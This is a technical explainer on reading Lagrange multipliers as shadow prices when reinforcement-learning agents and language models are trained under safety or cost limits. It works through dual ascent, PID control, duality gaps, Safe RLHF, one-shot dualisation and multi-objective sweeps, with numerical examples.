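*CSPO* (2026) describes λ as accumulating constraint violation. λ rises while cost is above the limit, so it peaks when cost comes back down to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes cost well below the limit, and λ falls until cost climbs back to it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) found this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, with cost and λ a quarter of a cycle apart.

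A run can therefore meet its limit at the moment its multiplier is furthest from the shadow price. Suppose in the running example that each round of training moves the model a fifth of the way towards the best model for the current multiplier, and η is 0.02. Starting from zero, the multiplier peaks at 2.0 after 12 rounds, just as harm reaches 4%. Harm then drops below 2% and returns to 4% after 29 rounds, when the multiplier is at a low of 1.54.

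The mathematics is that of a spring. Stooke and colleagues start from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which x is the vector of weights, f is a loss to minimise and g is the constraint violation. Continuous training then follows

x″ + A x′ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g,

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. The term with A damps the oscillation. Since A comes from the curvature of the loss and the constraint, there is little damping where both are nearly flat.

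When the harm budget is strict, the multiplier is slow to fall after an overshoot. With a 4% budget, the harm rate in the example can be up to 16 percentage points above the budget but at most 4 below it, so the multiplier can rise four times as fast as it can fall. With a budget of 0.1% and η = 0.05, the multiplier falls by at most 0.005 per round. If it overshoots to 3, it needs about 200 rounds to return to the true shadow price of 1.99. If the run ends sooner, the final multiplier will overstate the shadow price, even though the harm rate looks excellent.

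Proofs of convergence usually assume that the multiplier changes slowly compared with the policy. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists the default step sizes in three reference codebases, and in these the multiplier's step size is 117 to 167 times the policy's. The two step sizes have different units, and the policy may update many times between updates of the multiplier, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the multiplier changes too fast.

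The same paper identifies a less visible problem. In all three codebases, the policy update uses a learned cost critic, a network that predicts future cost, while the multiplier update uses the measured cost. If the critic underestimates by half how much the robot's actions affect cost, the multiplier λ has to be twice as large to have the same effect on the policy. The run then meets its limit with a steady λ, but λ is double the true shadow price.

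More training doesn't always help either. According to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), standard methods generally guarantee only that the average over training converges, and the final values may never settle. An average of λ over the later part of a run is therefore safer to report than its last value.

### PID updates

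Engineers have long dealt with similar oscillations in thermostats and autopilots. Stooke and colleagues observed that the standard update is what control theory calls integral control, because it responds only to the sum of past errors. They added a proportional and a derivative term, which gives PID control:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current violation, J_C − d. I is the running sum of violations, which can't go below zero, and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. The K's are tuning constants. The proportional term raises the charge as soon as cost exceeds the limit and removes that increase as soon as cost returns to the limit. The derivative term raises the charge while cost is climbing towards the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero leaves ordinary dual ascent.

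In their experiments, a large K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding the proportional term reduced violations while keeping returns high over a wide range of K_I.

The extra terms don't change the price once training settles, because Δ and ∂ are then zero and λ = K_I I. Before that, they make λ jump with every noisy cost measurement, so K_I I is the better estimate of the price. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) connects PI control, the version without the derivative term, to the older augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on the squared violation. That penalty is also zero when the policy exactly meets its limit.

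Some other remedies do change the price. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that oscillation near the limit is still common and describes methods that add a quadratic penalty on the multiplier. If the penalty is (τ/2)λ², training settles where cost equals d + τλ, slightly over the limit. With τ = 0.5, the running example would settle at 4.76% harm and a multiplier of 1.52. That multiplier is the correct price for a 4.76% budget, but a developer who assumed that the model met the 4% budget would understate the price of the 4% budget.

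### When the duality gap is zero

Even a fully converged multiplier is the slope of V, the curve of best achievable returns, only if there is no duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that a CMDP has no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare, and the developer can choose from all possible policies. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) had already shown that there is no gap between the corresponding linear programs under suitable conditions.

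The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are both averages weighted by this measure. If one policy spends 10% of its time on a risky action and another spends 30%, some third policy spends 20% on it and is also halfway between the two on every other state–action pair. Its expected reward and cost are then halfway between theirs. V is therefore concave, for the same reason as when a developer mixes two language-model policies. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that expected reward is not concave in the policy itself, but the theorem doesn't require it to be.

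Paternain and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. The shortest route crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. Suppose the safe route takes six more steps. Ignoring discounting, each extra percentage point of permitted risk is then worth 0.06 points of reward, so the price is 6 per unit of probability. The best policy always takes the unsafe bridge if the multiplier is below 6 and never takes it if the multiplier is above 6. Training can therefore find the right price while the policy keeps switching between the two routes.

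When they computed the best route exactly for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per round, it shrank more slowly and only to near zero. They also made the agent treat groups of neighbouring squares as one, which limited the policies it could represent. The gap grew with group size, and with very large groups the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

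For a finite network, they prove that the value found through multipliers is at most the true optimum and falls short of it by no more than

(B₀ + λB) × ε/(1 − γ).

B₀ and B are the maximum reward and cost per step, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. ε measures how closely the network can imitate any policy, as the largest total difference between their action probabilities in any state. If B₀ and B are 1, λ is 2, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the shortfall is at most 3, compared with a maximum return of 100.

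This bounds the value, but a shadow price is a slope, and two curves can be close together and still have different slopes. If the gap in the running example is at most half a point of accuracy at every budget, the multiplier at 4% could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.9.

The convergence theorem also assumes that each round of training gets within a fixed distance of the best policy for the current multiplier, which nobody can check for a large network. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that many networks output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, so they can't represent every policy.

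The theorem also fails if the limit has to hold in the worst of several possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which one transition probability is known only to lie within a range. The duality gap is positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single number. A developer who wants a safety limit to hold under all plausible conditions therefore can't assume the multiplier is the price.

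### Multipliers in 2,480 training runs

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues measured how return and cost vary with the multiplier in eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot problems (*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025, revised March 2026). In four tasks a simple robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four a walking or hopping robot moves as fast as it can under a speed limit. They trained policies for each task at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They also trained at two cost limits per task with three methods: dual ascent, PID and the fixed multiplier that looked best for that limit. With 10 random seeds per setting, this made 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

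Plotting return against cost gave an empirical Pareto frontier for each task. The frontier's slope is the shadow price, in return per unit of cost, and it varied greatly within some tasks. In Circle, a navigation task, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond, so tightening the cost limit from 150 to 100 loses little return, while tightening it from 20 to 10 loses a lot. In Button, the slope is roughly constant. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods at two or three limits per task, chosen from both steep and flat regions.

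The frontier for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from 25 to 300, and then steep again. The true curve V can't have this shape, because by the theorem its slope never increases as the limit loosens. Perfect training at fixed multipliers would also have found no points inside such a dent. The second steep region must therefore come from imperfect training, a limited network or noise. Spoor and colleagues suggest that averaging very different seeds may explain some smaller irregularities in the same task.

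The Hopper results at the two limits show how unreliable a price from a few runs can be.

| Method | Limit 25: return (cost) | Limit 400: return (cost) | Return gained per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,980 (428.9) | 1.63 |
| Dual ascent | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,683 (357.8) | 0.00 |
| PID | 1,444 (26.6) | 1,713 (347.5) | 0.84 |

The last column is the average price between the two policies. Its standard error, calculated from the spread in returns, is about 0.65 for the fixed multiplier, 0.14 for dual ascent and 0.53 for PID. The three methods trained the same robot on the same task, yet someone using dual ascent would conclude that the stricter limit does not reduce the return. No method was consistently best across the tasks, although Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting.

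Choosing a multiplier in advance didn't reliably produce the intended cost either. In Circle, the fixed multiplier for a limit of 25 gave an average cost of 4.75 and a return of 45.2. PID reached a cost of 23.4 and a return of 46.1. The two returns differ by only about one standard deviation between seeds. When return barely changes over such a wide range of costs, small errors in training can move the policy a long way along the frontier. A fixed multiplier gives the frontier's slope at whatever cost the policy reaches, so this multiplier, if it is a price at all, is the price at a cost of 4.75.

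There is a further obstacle to reading these multipliers as prices. Since the correct λ depends on the units of reward and cost, a change of units upsets a controller tuned for the old ones. Stooke and colleagues solved this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio

β = size of the reward gradient ÷ size of the cost gradient,

and Spoor and colleagues did the same. The charge that the policy actually faces is then λβ, so the implied price is λ times this ratio. If λ is 0.8 and the reward gradient is three times as large as the cost gradient, the price is 2.4 units of return per unit of cost.

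At an exact optimum where the limit binds, the reward gradient equals the price times the cost gradient, so the ratio β equals the price and the normalised λ is 1 in every task. The λ values that Spoor and colleagues selected range from 0.07 for Hopper at a limit of 400 to 7.95 for Button at a limit of 10. The differences from 1 probably reflect noisy gradients and incomplete training. Within every task, λ was larger at the stricter limit, as theory predicts for prices. Comparing λ between tasks wouldn't show where safety requires giving up more reward, and the slope of the frontier is a better source for that.

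### A multiplier in units of accuracy

Robot returns have no obvious meaning outside the task. *CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering system trained with multipliers that are much easier to interpret. The system searches a knowledge graph, a database of facts linked by relations. Three agents decide which facts to add, which links to follow and which text to give to a language model. The system has budgets for graph edits, search steps and tokens, each with its own multiplier.

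These limits are on computing resources, not harm, but the mathematics is the same. Because the objective is the share of questions answered exactly right, each multiplier is the accuracy gained per extra unit of budget. A converged multiplier of 0.004 on search steps would mean that allowing an average of one more step per question raises accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. A developer could interpret the multiplier on a limit on harmful answers the same way if the training objective were accuracy.

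The multipliers in the experiment had probably not settled. On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, the trained system's latency averaged 0.738 in normalised units, above the budget of 0.7, and the system met its constraints only 34% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report a multiplier of 0.004 and treat it as evidence of stronger constraint learning than a rival method's 0.001. Dual ascent keeps raising a multiplier while its budget is exceeded, so the multiplier's value at that stage depends on the step size and the length of the run, and the true shadow price could be much higher.

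Another of their comparisons appears to give a negative price. A version without multipliers used 28% more graph edits and 8% more time than the full system but was less accurate (85.0% against 87.3%). Removing a limit can't lower the best achievable accuracy, so the version without multipliers must have fallen short of its optimum. The difference reflects how well each version trained, so we can't use it to price the budgets.

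### What to log before quoting a multiplier

A developer should log λ and the measured cost throughout training, and report their averages over a final stretch in which neither is drifting. If the run used PID, the developer should also log the integral term separately, and if it normalised gradients, the ratio β. It also helps to train twice, starting the multiplier well below the expected price in the first run and well above it in the second. Without oscillation, stopping too early gives a price that is too low in the first run and too high in the second, so a large difference between the two prices shows that training hasn't converged.

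The remaining violation matters as much as the multiplier λ. If average cost is above the limit, λ is still rising, and if no policy can meet the limit, it will rise indefinitely. If cost is below the limit and λ is positive, λ is still falling. When the gap between cost and the limit is small and steady, λ should be reported as the price at the cost the policy reached, not at the limit.

The spread across seeds shows how precise the estimate of the shadow price is. If ten seeds give multipliers that average 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.0. The interval reflects only the randomness of training, so an error common to all the seeds, such as bias in the cost critic, would not widen it.

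Different seeds can also produce different multipliers when the curve has a kink at the limit. In a finite CMDP, V is piecewise linear. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, with collision risks of 0%, 4% and 10% and returns of 3, 8 and 10. Below a limit of 4%, each extra percentage point of permitted risk adds 1.25 units of return; above 4%, it adds about 0.33. At exactly 4%, every multiplier between 0.33 and 1.25 is valid, so two fully converged runs could end with multipliers of 0.4 and 1.2.

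A developer can check for a kink by training at limits slightly above and below the chosen one. For the delivery robot, the multiplier would be 1.25 at a 3.5% limit, which is the shadow price of tightening, and 0.33 at 4.5%, which is the shadow price of loosening. The same test in the running example gives 1.65 and 1.55, which are close enough to report a single shadow price of 1.6.

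## Computing the price when a language model is trained under a safety limit

In the robot tasks, the multiplier came close to the shadow price only after a long training run, and sometimes not even then. In language-model training, the KL penalty lets a developer calculate the multiplier from the starting model's responses before any training.

### Safe RLHF

Most of this work builds on Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023. If r is the reward model's score and c the cost model's, Safe RLHF trains a language model to

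maximise E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ d.

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and E is an average over prompts and responses. Safe RLHF solves the problem by dual ascent. For Beaver-v3, a model trained this way, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* lists a starting multiplier of 1, a multiplier step size of 0.04, β = 0.1 and a cost limit of −3.

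Safe RLHF still compares well with other methods. In the same paper's comparison of about eight safety-trained models, Beaver-v3, which was trained with Safe RLHF, had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness on prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset. The paper's own method did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* retrained Safe RLHF on a smaller Llama model and also found that it gave the best trade-off of the methods tested.

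Safe RLHF has the usual weakness of dual ascent as a way to measure prices, because it updates λ before finding the best model for the current λ. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to calculate λ without training.

### Calculating the multiplier from samples

For any fixed λ, the best policy has a known formula:

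π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp((r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β) / Z_λ(x).

This is the starting model with its probabilities tilted towards responses y with high reward and low harm. Z_λ(x) is the average of the exponential term over the starting model's responses to prompt x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why no policy does better, solve the formula for r − λc and substitute it into the objective. For any policy π,

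E[r − λc] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β E[ln Z_λ(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π is the tilted policy. Adding the constant λd gives the highest value of the Lagrangian,

D(λ) = β E[ln Z_λ(x)] + λd.

The optimal multiplier λ* minimises D. Z_λ is an average over the starting model's responses, so a developer can sample and score those responses once, then calculate D for as many values of λ and d as needed.

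The slope of D is the limit d minus the tilted policy's expected harm. Its second derivative is

D″(λ) = E[Var(c)] / β,

where Var(c) is the variance of harm among the tilted policy's responses to the same prompt. A variance can't be negative, so expected harm never rises as λ rises. The developer can therefore find λ* by binary search: try a multiplier in the middle of the range, raise it if expected harm is over the limit, lower it if harm is under, and repeat.

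The second derivative also gives the rate at which the price λ* rises as the limit tightens, which is β/E[Var(c)] per unit of tightening. If the tilted policy's responses to each prompt are almost equally harmful, the variance is small and the price rises steeply.

### What the KL penalty does to the price

The multiplier λ* is the price in units of the whole objective, reward minus the KL penalty, so it can differ a lot from the loss of reward alone.

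Suppose that a model has only two possible responses to a prompt. A full answer has a reward of 1 and a harm of 1, and a refusal has 0 for both. The starting model gives each half the time, and β is 1. The tilted policy gives the full answer with probability

e^(1−λ) / (1 + e^(1−λ)),

which is also its expected harm. Setting this equal to d gives

λ* = 1 − ln(d/(1 − d)).

With no limit, the model would answer fully 73% of the time, so any limit looser than that has a price of zero. The table shows the results for three stricter limits. The last two columns give the changes per unit of tightening.

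| Harm limit d | Multiplier λ* | Loss of reward | Change in KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.595 | 1 | −0.405 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.386 | 1 | +1.386 |

Replacing a full answer with a refusal always loses one unit of reward per unit of harm removed. But when the limit is 0.6, tightening it also moves the model back towards its 50–50 starting point, which reduces the KL penalty and makes the multiplier smaller than the loss of reward. When the limit is 0.2, tightening it moves the model further from the starting point, which increases the KL penalty and makes the multiplier more than twice the loss of reward.

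In general, if R(d) and K(d) are the expected reward and KL divergence of the best model at limit d,

λ* = R′(d) − βK′(d).

A developer who wants the price in reward alone needs R′(d), and can get it from the samples already collected. Differentiating the tilted policy's expected reward and expected harm with respect to λ, and dividing one by the other, gives

R′(d) = E[Cov(r, c)] / E[Var(c)].

The covariance and variance are again taken over the tilted policy's responses to the same prompt. R′(d) is the slope of a regression of reward on harm, and it equals 1 in the two-response example. If safer responses to a prompt are on average as helpful as harmful ones, R′(d) is zero and a positive λ* comes only from the KL penalty.

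A smaller β brings the multiplier closer to the loss of reward. With β = 0.1, the value Safe RLHF used, the multipliers in the example are 0.96 at a limit of 0.6 and 1.14 at 0.2. But a small β lets the model exploit errors in the reward model and makes the calculation depend on the few sampled responses with the highest scores.

Reporting R′(d) alongside λ* is better than reporting λ* alone, because the KL penalty's weight β is usually a tuning choice rather than a measured loss of quality. The penalty still arguably belongs in the alignment tax, since developers add it to protect quality that the reward model doesn't capture.

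### How well the calculation predicts real training

Huang and colleagues tested the calculation on Alpaca-7B, a model that gives both safe and unsafe answers. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. They then calculated the multiplier for eight safety requirements and used these multipliers to train models. The loosest requirement allowed the average safety score to fall by up to 1.4 units, and the strictest required it to rise by at least 5.4.

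The trained models' safety scores improved by close to the predicted amounts and nearly met the requirements. This is good evidence for the calculated link between λ and the cost score. It doesn't show that the models were safer by any other measure, since the predictions and the results both came from the same cost model.

The calculation needs many responses per prompt. Huang and colleagues found that the estimate of λ* stabilized with about 600 prompts, but was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially when the safety limit was strict. The two-response example suggests why. With only two sampled responses per prompt, a quarter of the pairs contain two full answers and no refusal. Expected harm then can't fall below 0.25 however large λ is, so a limit of 0.2 looks impossible to meet. With five responses per prompt, the limit can be met, but the calculated multiplier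 is about 2.74 instead of the true 2.39.

### Applying the price without retraining

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses the same calculation without changing the language model's weights. Its method, LARA, first calculates λ* from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. For each new prompt, the model then writes 20 responses, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λ*c.

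The results for Llama-3.2-3B show how quickly the price can rise:

| Cost limit | Calculated multiplier | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0.000 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |

A limit of −5 was impossible to meet. Near the lowest achievable cost, almost every prompt already gets the safest of its 20 responses, so reducing the cost further gives up a lot of reward for very little safety.

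LARA deliberately sets these multipliers too high. It recalculates λ* on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data and uses the 97.5th percentile, in case the prompts in use differ from those in calibration. At a limit of −3.5, choosing by reward alone already gives an average cost of −3.503, so the multiplier should be zero, but LARA uses 0.066. At a limit of −4, the measured cost is 0.13 lower than it needs to be, and interpolating between the rows suggests that a multiplier of about 0.42 would have been enough.

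That figure of 0.42 is also easier to interpret. When λ is set so that the chosen responses exactly meet the cost limit, picking the highest r − λc out of 20 responses maximises expected reward within that limit. This problem has no KL penalty, so λ is the price in reward alone for a system that chooses from 20 responses.

The paper also proves a bound on the error in λ*, but the bound is far too loose to give a useful margin of error. If reward and cost scores lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search covers multipliers up to 2, then with 2,000 prompts, 20 responses per prompt and 95% confidence, the limited number of prompts adds 0.21 to the bound and the limited number of responses adds about 18,000. Reducing the second term to 1 would take more than six billion responses per prompt. The term is so large because the bound has to allow for a rare response with an extreme score dominating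 the average of the exponentials. Real errors are probably much smaller, but resampling the calibration data can't remove the upward bias that Huang and colleagues found with small numbers of responses.

### What a price of 0.6 means

A multiplier of 0.6 means that lowering the average cost score by one unit reduces the objective by 0.6 reward units, if the price stays constant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers would prefer a response that scores 0.6 lower about 35% of the time:

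1/(1 + e^0.6) ≈ 0.35.

If the whole 0.6 were a loss of reward, gaining one unit of safety would lower the safer response's win rate on helpfulness from 50% to 35%. But the price is far from constant here, climbing from zero to 17 as the cost falls by about one unit, so a smaller step is more realistic. Tightening the limit by 0.1 would lose about 0.06 reward units, and the safer response would win 48.5% of the time.

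For Qwen-2.5-3B, the paper set a limit of 0.8 and calculated a multiplier of 2.0, which corresponds to a 12% win rate per unit. This doesn't show that safety reduces Qwen's win rate more than three times as much as Llama's, because the two limits are at different points on different trade-off curves. The comparison also requires the scores to mean the same thing for both models.

According to a separate pair of learned scorers, increasing Llama's multiplier from 0.6 to 2 made little difference to safety but reduced helpfulness. This fits the table, where raising the multiplier from 0.605 to 1.662 lowers the average cost by only 0.245. When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses from 1 to 10, its ratings for both helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2, so by this measure the multiplier seemed to sacrifice almost no helpfulness but also added almost no safety.

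*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* attributes this to the judge. Across all methods and multipliers, GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers, so the judge may have been rating general quality both times. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* similarly found that GPT-4 tended to rate safer models as more helpful on safety-related prompts. But the ratings would also stay flat if choosing by r − λc changed the learned scores without changing much that a reader would notice. Human ratings of the same responses could help distinguish these explanations.

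### Primal-dual DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the tilted formula for the reward, which lets it train a language model on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. If π_r is the best policy for reward r with a KL penalty, then r(x,y) equals β ln(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when labelers compare two responses to the same prompt.

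*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* extends this to safety limits. It first trains a helpful-only model, π_r, with ordinary DPO. Applying the tilted formula to both π_r and the safe model π_λ gives

c(x,y) = (β/λ) ln(π_r(y|x)/π_λ(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The method treats a response as more harmful the more its probability drops from the helpful-only model to the safe one. The second stage of training adjusts π_λ until these implied harm scores match the labelers' judgements of which responses are more harmful. This requires training two models instead of Safe RLHF's three, which saves a lot of memory.

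The simplest version fixes λ in advance. If training works perfectly, λ is then the shadow price at whatever cost the model reaches. An adaptive version starts from the model trained at λ = 2 and adjusts the multiplier for 20 training steps, using a learned cost model to check the limit. The paper reports results for four limits, from which we can calculate an average price between neighbouring rows:

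| Cost limit | Measured cost | Measured reward | Reward gained per unit of cost, from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 | – |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 | 3.84 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 | 5.42 |

As expected, a looser limit gives more harm and more reward. But the values in the last column can't be used as shadow prices. With a fixed multiplier of 3, the simpler version reached a cost of −10.60 and a reward of 0.14, beating three of the four rows on both measures. Most of the reward lost in those rows was not needed for safety. Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 also raised reward by 5.7 units, more than 1,100 per unit of the limit, although the method capped the multiplier at 10.

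The adaptive runs were probably too short to settle. They also used one cost model to enforce the limit and another to measure the results, which is why the measured costs in the table are so far from the limits.

The paper's theory contains a more useful check on a reported price. If any model is strictly within the limit, the shadow price can't exceed

(best objective at the limit − that model's objective) / (limit − that model's harm).

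A model that refuses every risky request could be used to find an upper limit on the price. In the running example, the best model with no harmful responses has 55% accuracy, compared with 62.2% at a budget of 4%. The price at 4% is therefore at most 7.2/4 = 1.8 points of accuracy per percentage point of harm, so a multiplier of 3 from that training run would have to be wrong. The true price is 1.6.

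### The gap left by a finite network

A real network can only approximate the tilted policy, and the error is called the parametrisation gap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, note that methods that calculate λ only once don't reach the optimum among policies the network can represent. Their method returns to dual ascent, and they prove that it finds the best constrained policy up to the parametrisation gap.

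Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, give a bound like that of Paternain and colleagues for training with a KL penalty. The value found through multipliers exceeds the network's true optimum by at most

(β + B + Bλ)ν.

B is the largest possible size of the reward or of the difference between a response's score and its limit, and ν measures how closely the network can imitate any policy. λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter limit, or the sum of the multipliers if there are several limits. The guarantee weakens as this shadow price rises. If β is 0.1, B is 1 and ν is 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.021 at a multiplier of 1 and 0.181 at a multiplier of 17.

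An error in the objective also limits how wrong the multiplier can be, provided that the dual function D is sufficiently curved. By an argument in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, if restricting the developer to a finite network lowers D by at most G, the multiplier changes by at most

√(2G/μ),

where μ is the smallest second derivative of D between the two multipliers. In the running example, G = 0.5 and μ = 10 give a possible error of 0.32, which is the range of about 1.3 to 1.9 found earlier. For a language model with a KL penalty, μ comes from E[Var(c)]/β, so the developer can estimate it from the sampled responses. The gap G is harder to estimate, because nobody can measure ν directly for a large network.

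Even with the optimal multiplier, a trained network may break its limit. The same paper describes a small network trained to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with limits on how much its predictions could change with a person's gender or race. After accuracy settled, the network still broke at least one limit in 85% of training iterations. Making the model more expressive reduced the largest violations by up to a factor of ten.

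Chen and colleagues applied constrained training to language models that turn questions into database queries. The reward was 1 if a query returned the right result and 0 otherwise, and the model had to meet five requirements at least 95% of the time. One requirement was that the query run. Because the reward measures accuracy, the multipliers are in units of accuracy apart from the KL penalty, as in CLAUSE.

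The paper's 3-billion-parameter model, trained under constraints, answered 82.0% of questions correctly on the development set of Spider, a standard test. A model trained with a hand-designed mixture of rewards scored 79.3% in the paper's reproduction. The result shows that constraints can be a better way to train for several aims than weights chosen by hand. It doesn't show that the requirements had a negative price, because the other model was also rewarded for format and for queries that run.

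### Augmented Lagrangians and barriers

If the curve of outcomes that a network can reach isn't concave, there may be no multiplier that makes training settle at the limit. Suppose that a network's accuracy at a harm rate of h percent is

50 + 0.05h²

for h between 0 and 20, and the limit is 4%. With a multiplier below 1, the best model has 20% harm, and with a multiplier above 1, it has none. No multiplier gives 4%.

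With an augmented Lagrangian's penalty on the squared violation, the charge for a little more harm becomes

max(0, λ + ρ(h − d)),

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The charge now increases with harm, which can hold the model at a point where a constant charge can't. In the example, λ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2 make the model with 4% harm the best one. Its accuracy is 50.8%.

The multiplier of 0.4 is the slope of the network's own curve at 4%, so it is the right price for a very small change in the limit. But it no longer gives an upper bound on the gain from a large change. Loosening the limit from 4% to 20% would raise accuracy by 19.2 points, more than the 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 points that such a bound would allow.

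The ordinary multiplier of 1 is also a correct price, but for a system that mixes two models. If the developer sent a random fifth of prompts to the model with 20% harm and the rest to the model with none, average harm would be 4% and accuracy would be 54%. Each further percentage point of harm would add one point of accuracy. A developer therefore has to say whether a price refers to a single network or to a mixture of networks. Few developers would want to deploy this mixture, since it deliberately sends some users to a much less safe model.

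Before an augmented Lagrangian has converged, the price is the whole charge, not just λ. In the original running example, with λ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5, the best model has 4.17% harm and the charge is 1.58, which is the correct price at that level of harm. The usual next step is to set λ to 1.58 and train again, which brings harm closer to 4% and λ closer to 1.6.

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *L3Ms*, instead fine-tune language models with logarithmic barriers, which penalise a model increasingly as its harm h approaches the limit d from below. If the developer adds t ln(d − h) to the objective, the implied price is t/(d − h), even though the method has no explicit multiplier. With t = 0.5 and a 4% limit, the running example settles at 3.69% harm, and the implied price is 0.5/0.307 = 1.63. This is the correct price at 3.69%, slightly above the price of 1.6 at the limit. Reducing t during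 training moves the model closer to the limit and the implied price closer to 1.6.

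## Tracing the trade-off curve with multi-objective training

The shadow price at one safety limit can be very different from the price at another, so a developer who hasn't settled on a limit needs the whole trade-off curve. Multi-objective training produces a range of models, from the most capable to the safest, and the slope between neighbouring models gives the shadow price. Developers can also use the slope to check any multiplier from constrained training.

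### Sweeping reward weights

The original method is multi-objective RLHF. The developer trains a language model on a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, then starts again with different weights. For accuracy f and harm h, each run maximises

wf − (1 − w)h

for some w between 0 and 1. Dividing by w gives f − λh with λ = (1 − w)/w, which is the Lagrangian without its constant term. The ratio of the weights is therefore the shadow price at whatever harm rate the model reaches.

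If training finds the true maximum and both weights are positive, the model is on the Pareto frontier. If w, the weight on accuracy, is 0, training can stop at a harmless model that is less accurate than it could be.

Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced models. In the running example, raising w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives four models with no harm, six with harm of 10% or more, and only one in between, at 5%. A developer interested in a 4% harm budget would learn more from evenly spaced values of λ.

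If the KL penalty's coefficient stays fixed, changing the weight on helpfulness, w, also changes how strong the penalty is relative to helpfulness. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses a coefficient of 0.2. At that value, the penalty per unit of helpfulness is 0.2/w, which is 0.4 at equal weights and 2 when w is 0.1. The models then come from different trade-off curves, and the slope between them isn't the shadow price on any one curve. Keeping the weight on helpfulness at 1 and changing only λ avoids this.

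Training a separate model for each weighting takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues needed 102 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model at eleven weightings, or about nine GPU-hours each. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) introduced multi-objective DPO, which reduces the compute needed for each run by avoiding reinforcement learning. In theory it gives the same models as multi-objective RLHF, but the developer still has to train one for every weighting.

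A developer can use the results of a sweep to test whether training worked. If two models are trained at multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, where λ₂ is larger, and each is the best model for its own multiplier, the average price between them must lie between λ₁ and λ₂. In the running example, multipliers of 1 and 1.6 give harm rates of 10% and 4% and accuracies of 70% and 62.2%. Accuracy falls by 7.8 points and harm by 6, so the average price is 1.3, which is within the range. A result outside the range, by more than noise can explain, means that at least one run did not find the best model for its multiplier. The test works even if the curve has dents, but if training includes a KL penalty, the developer has to subtract the penalty from f.

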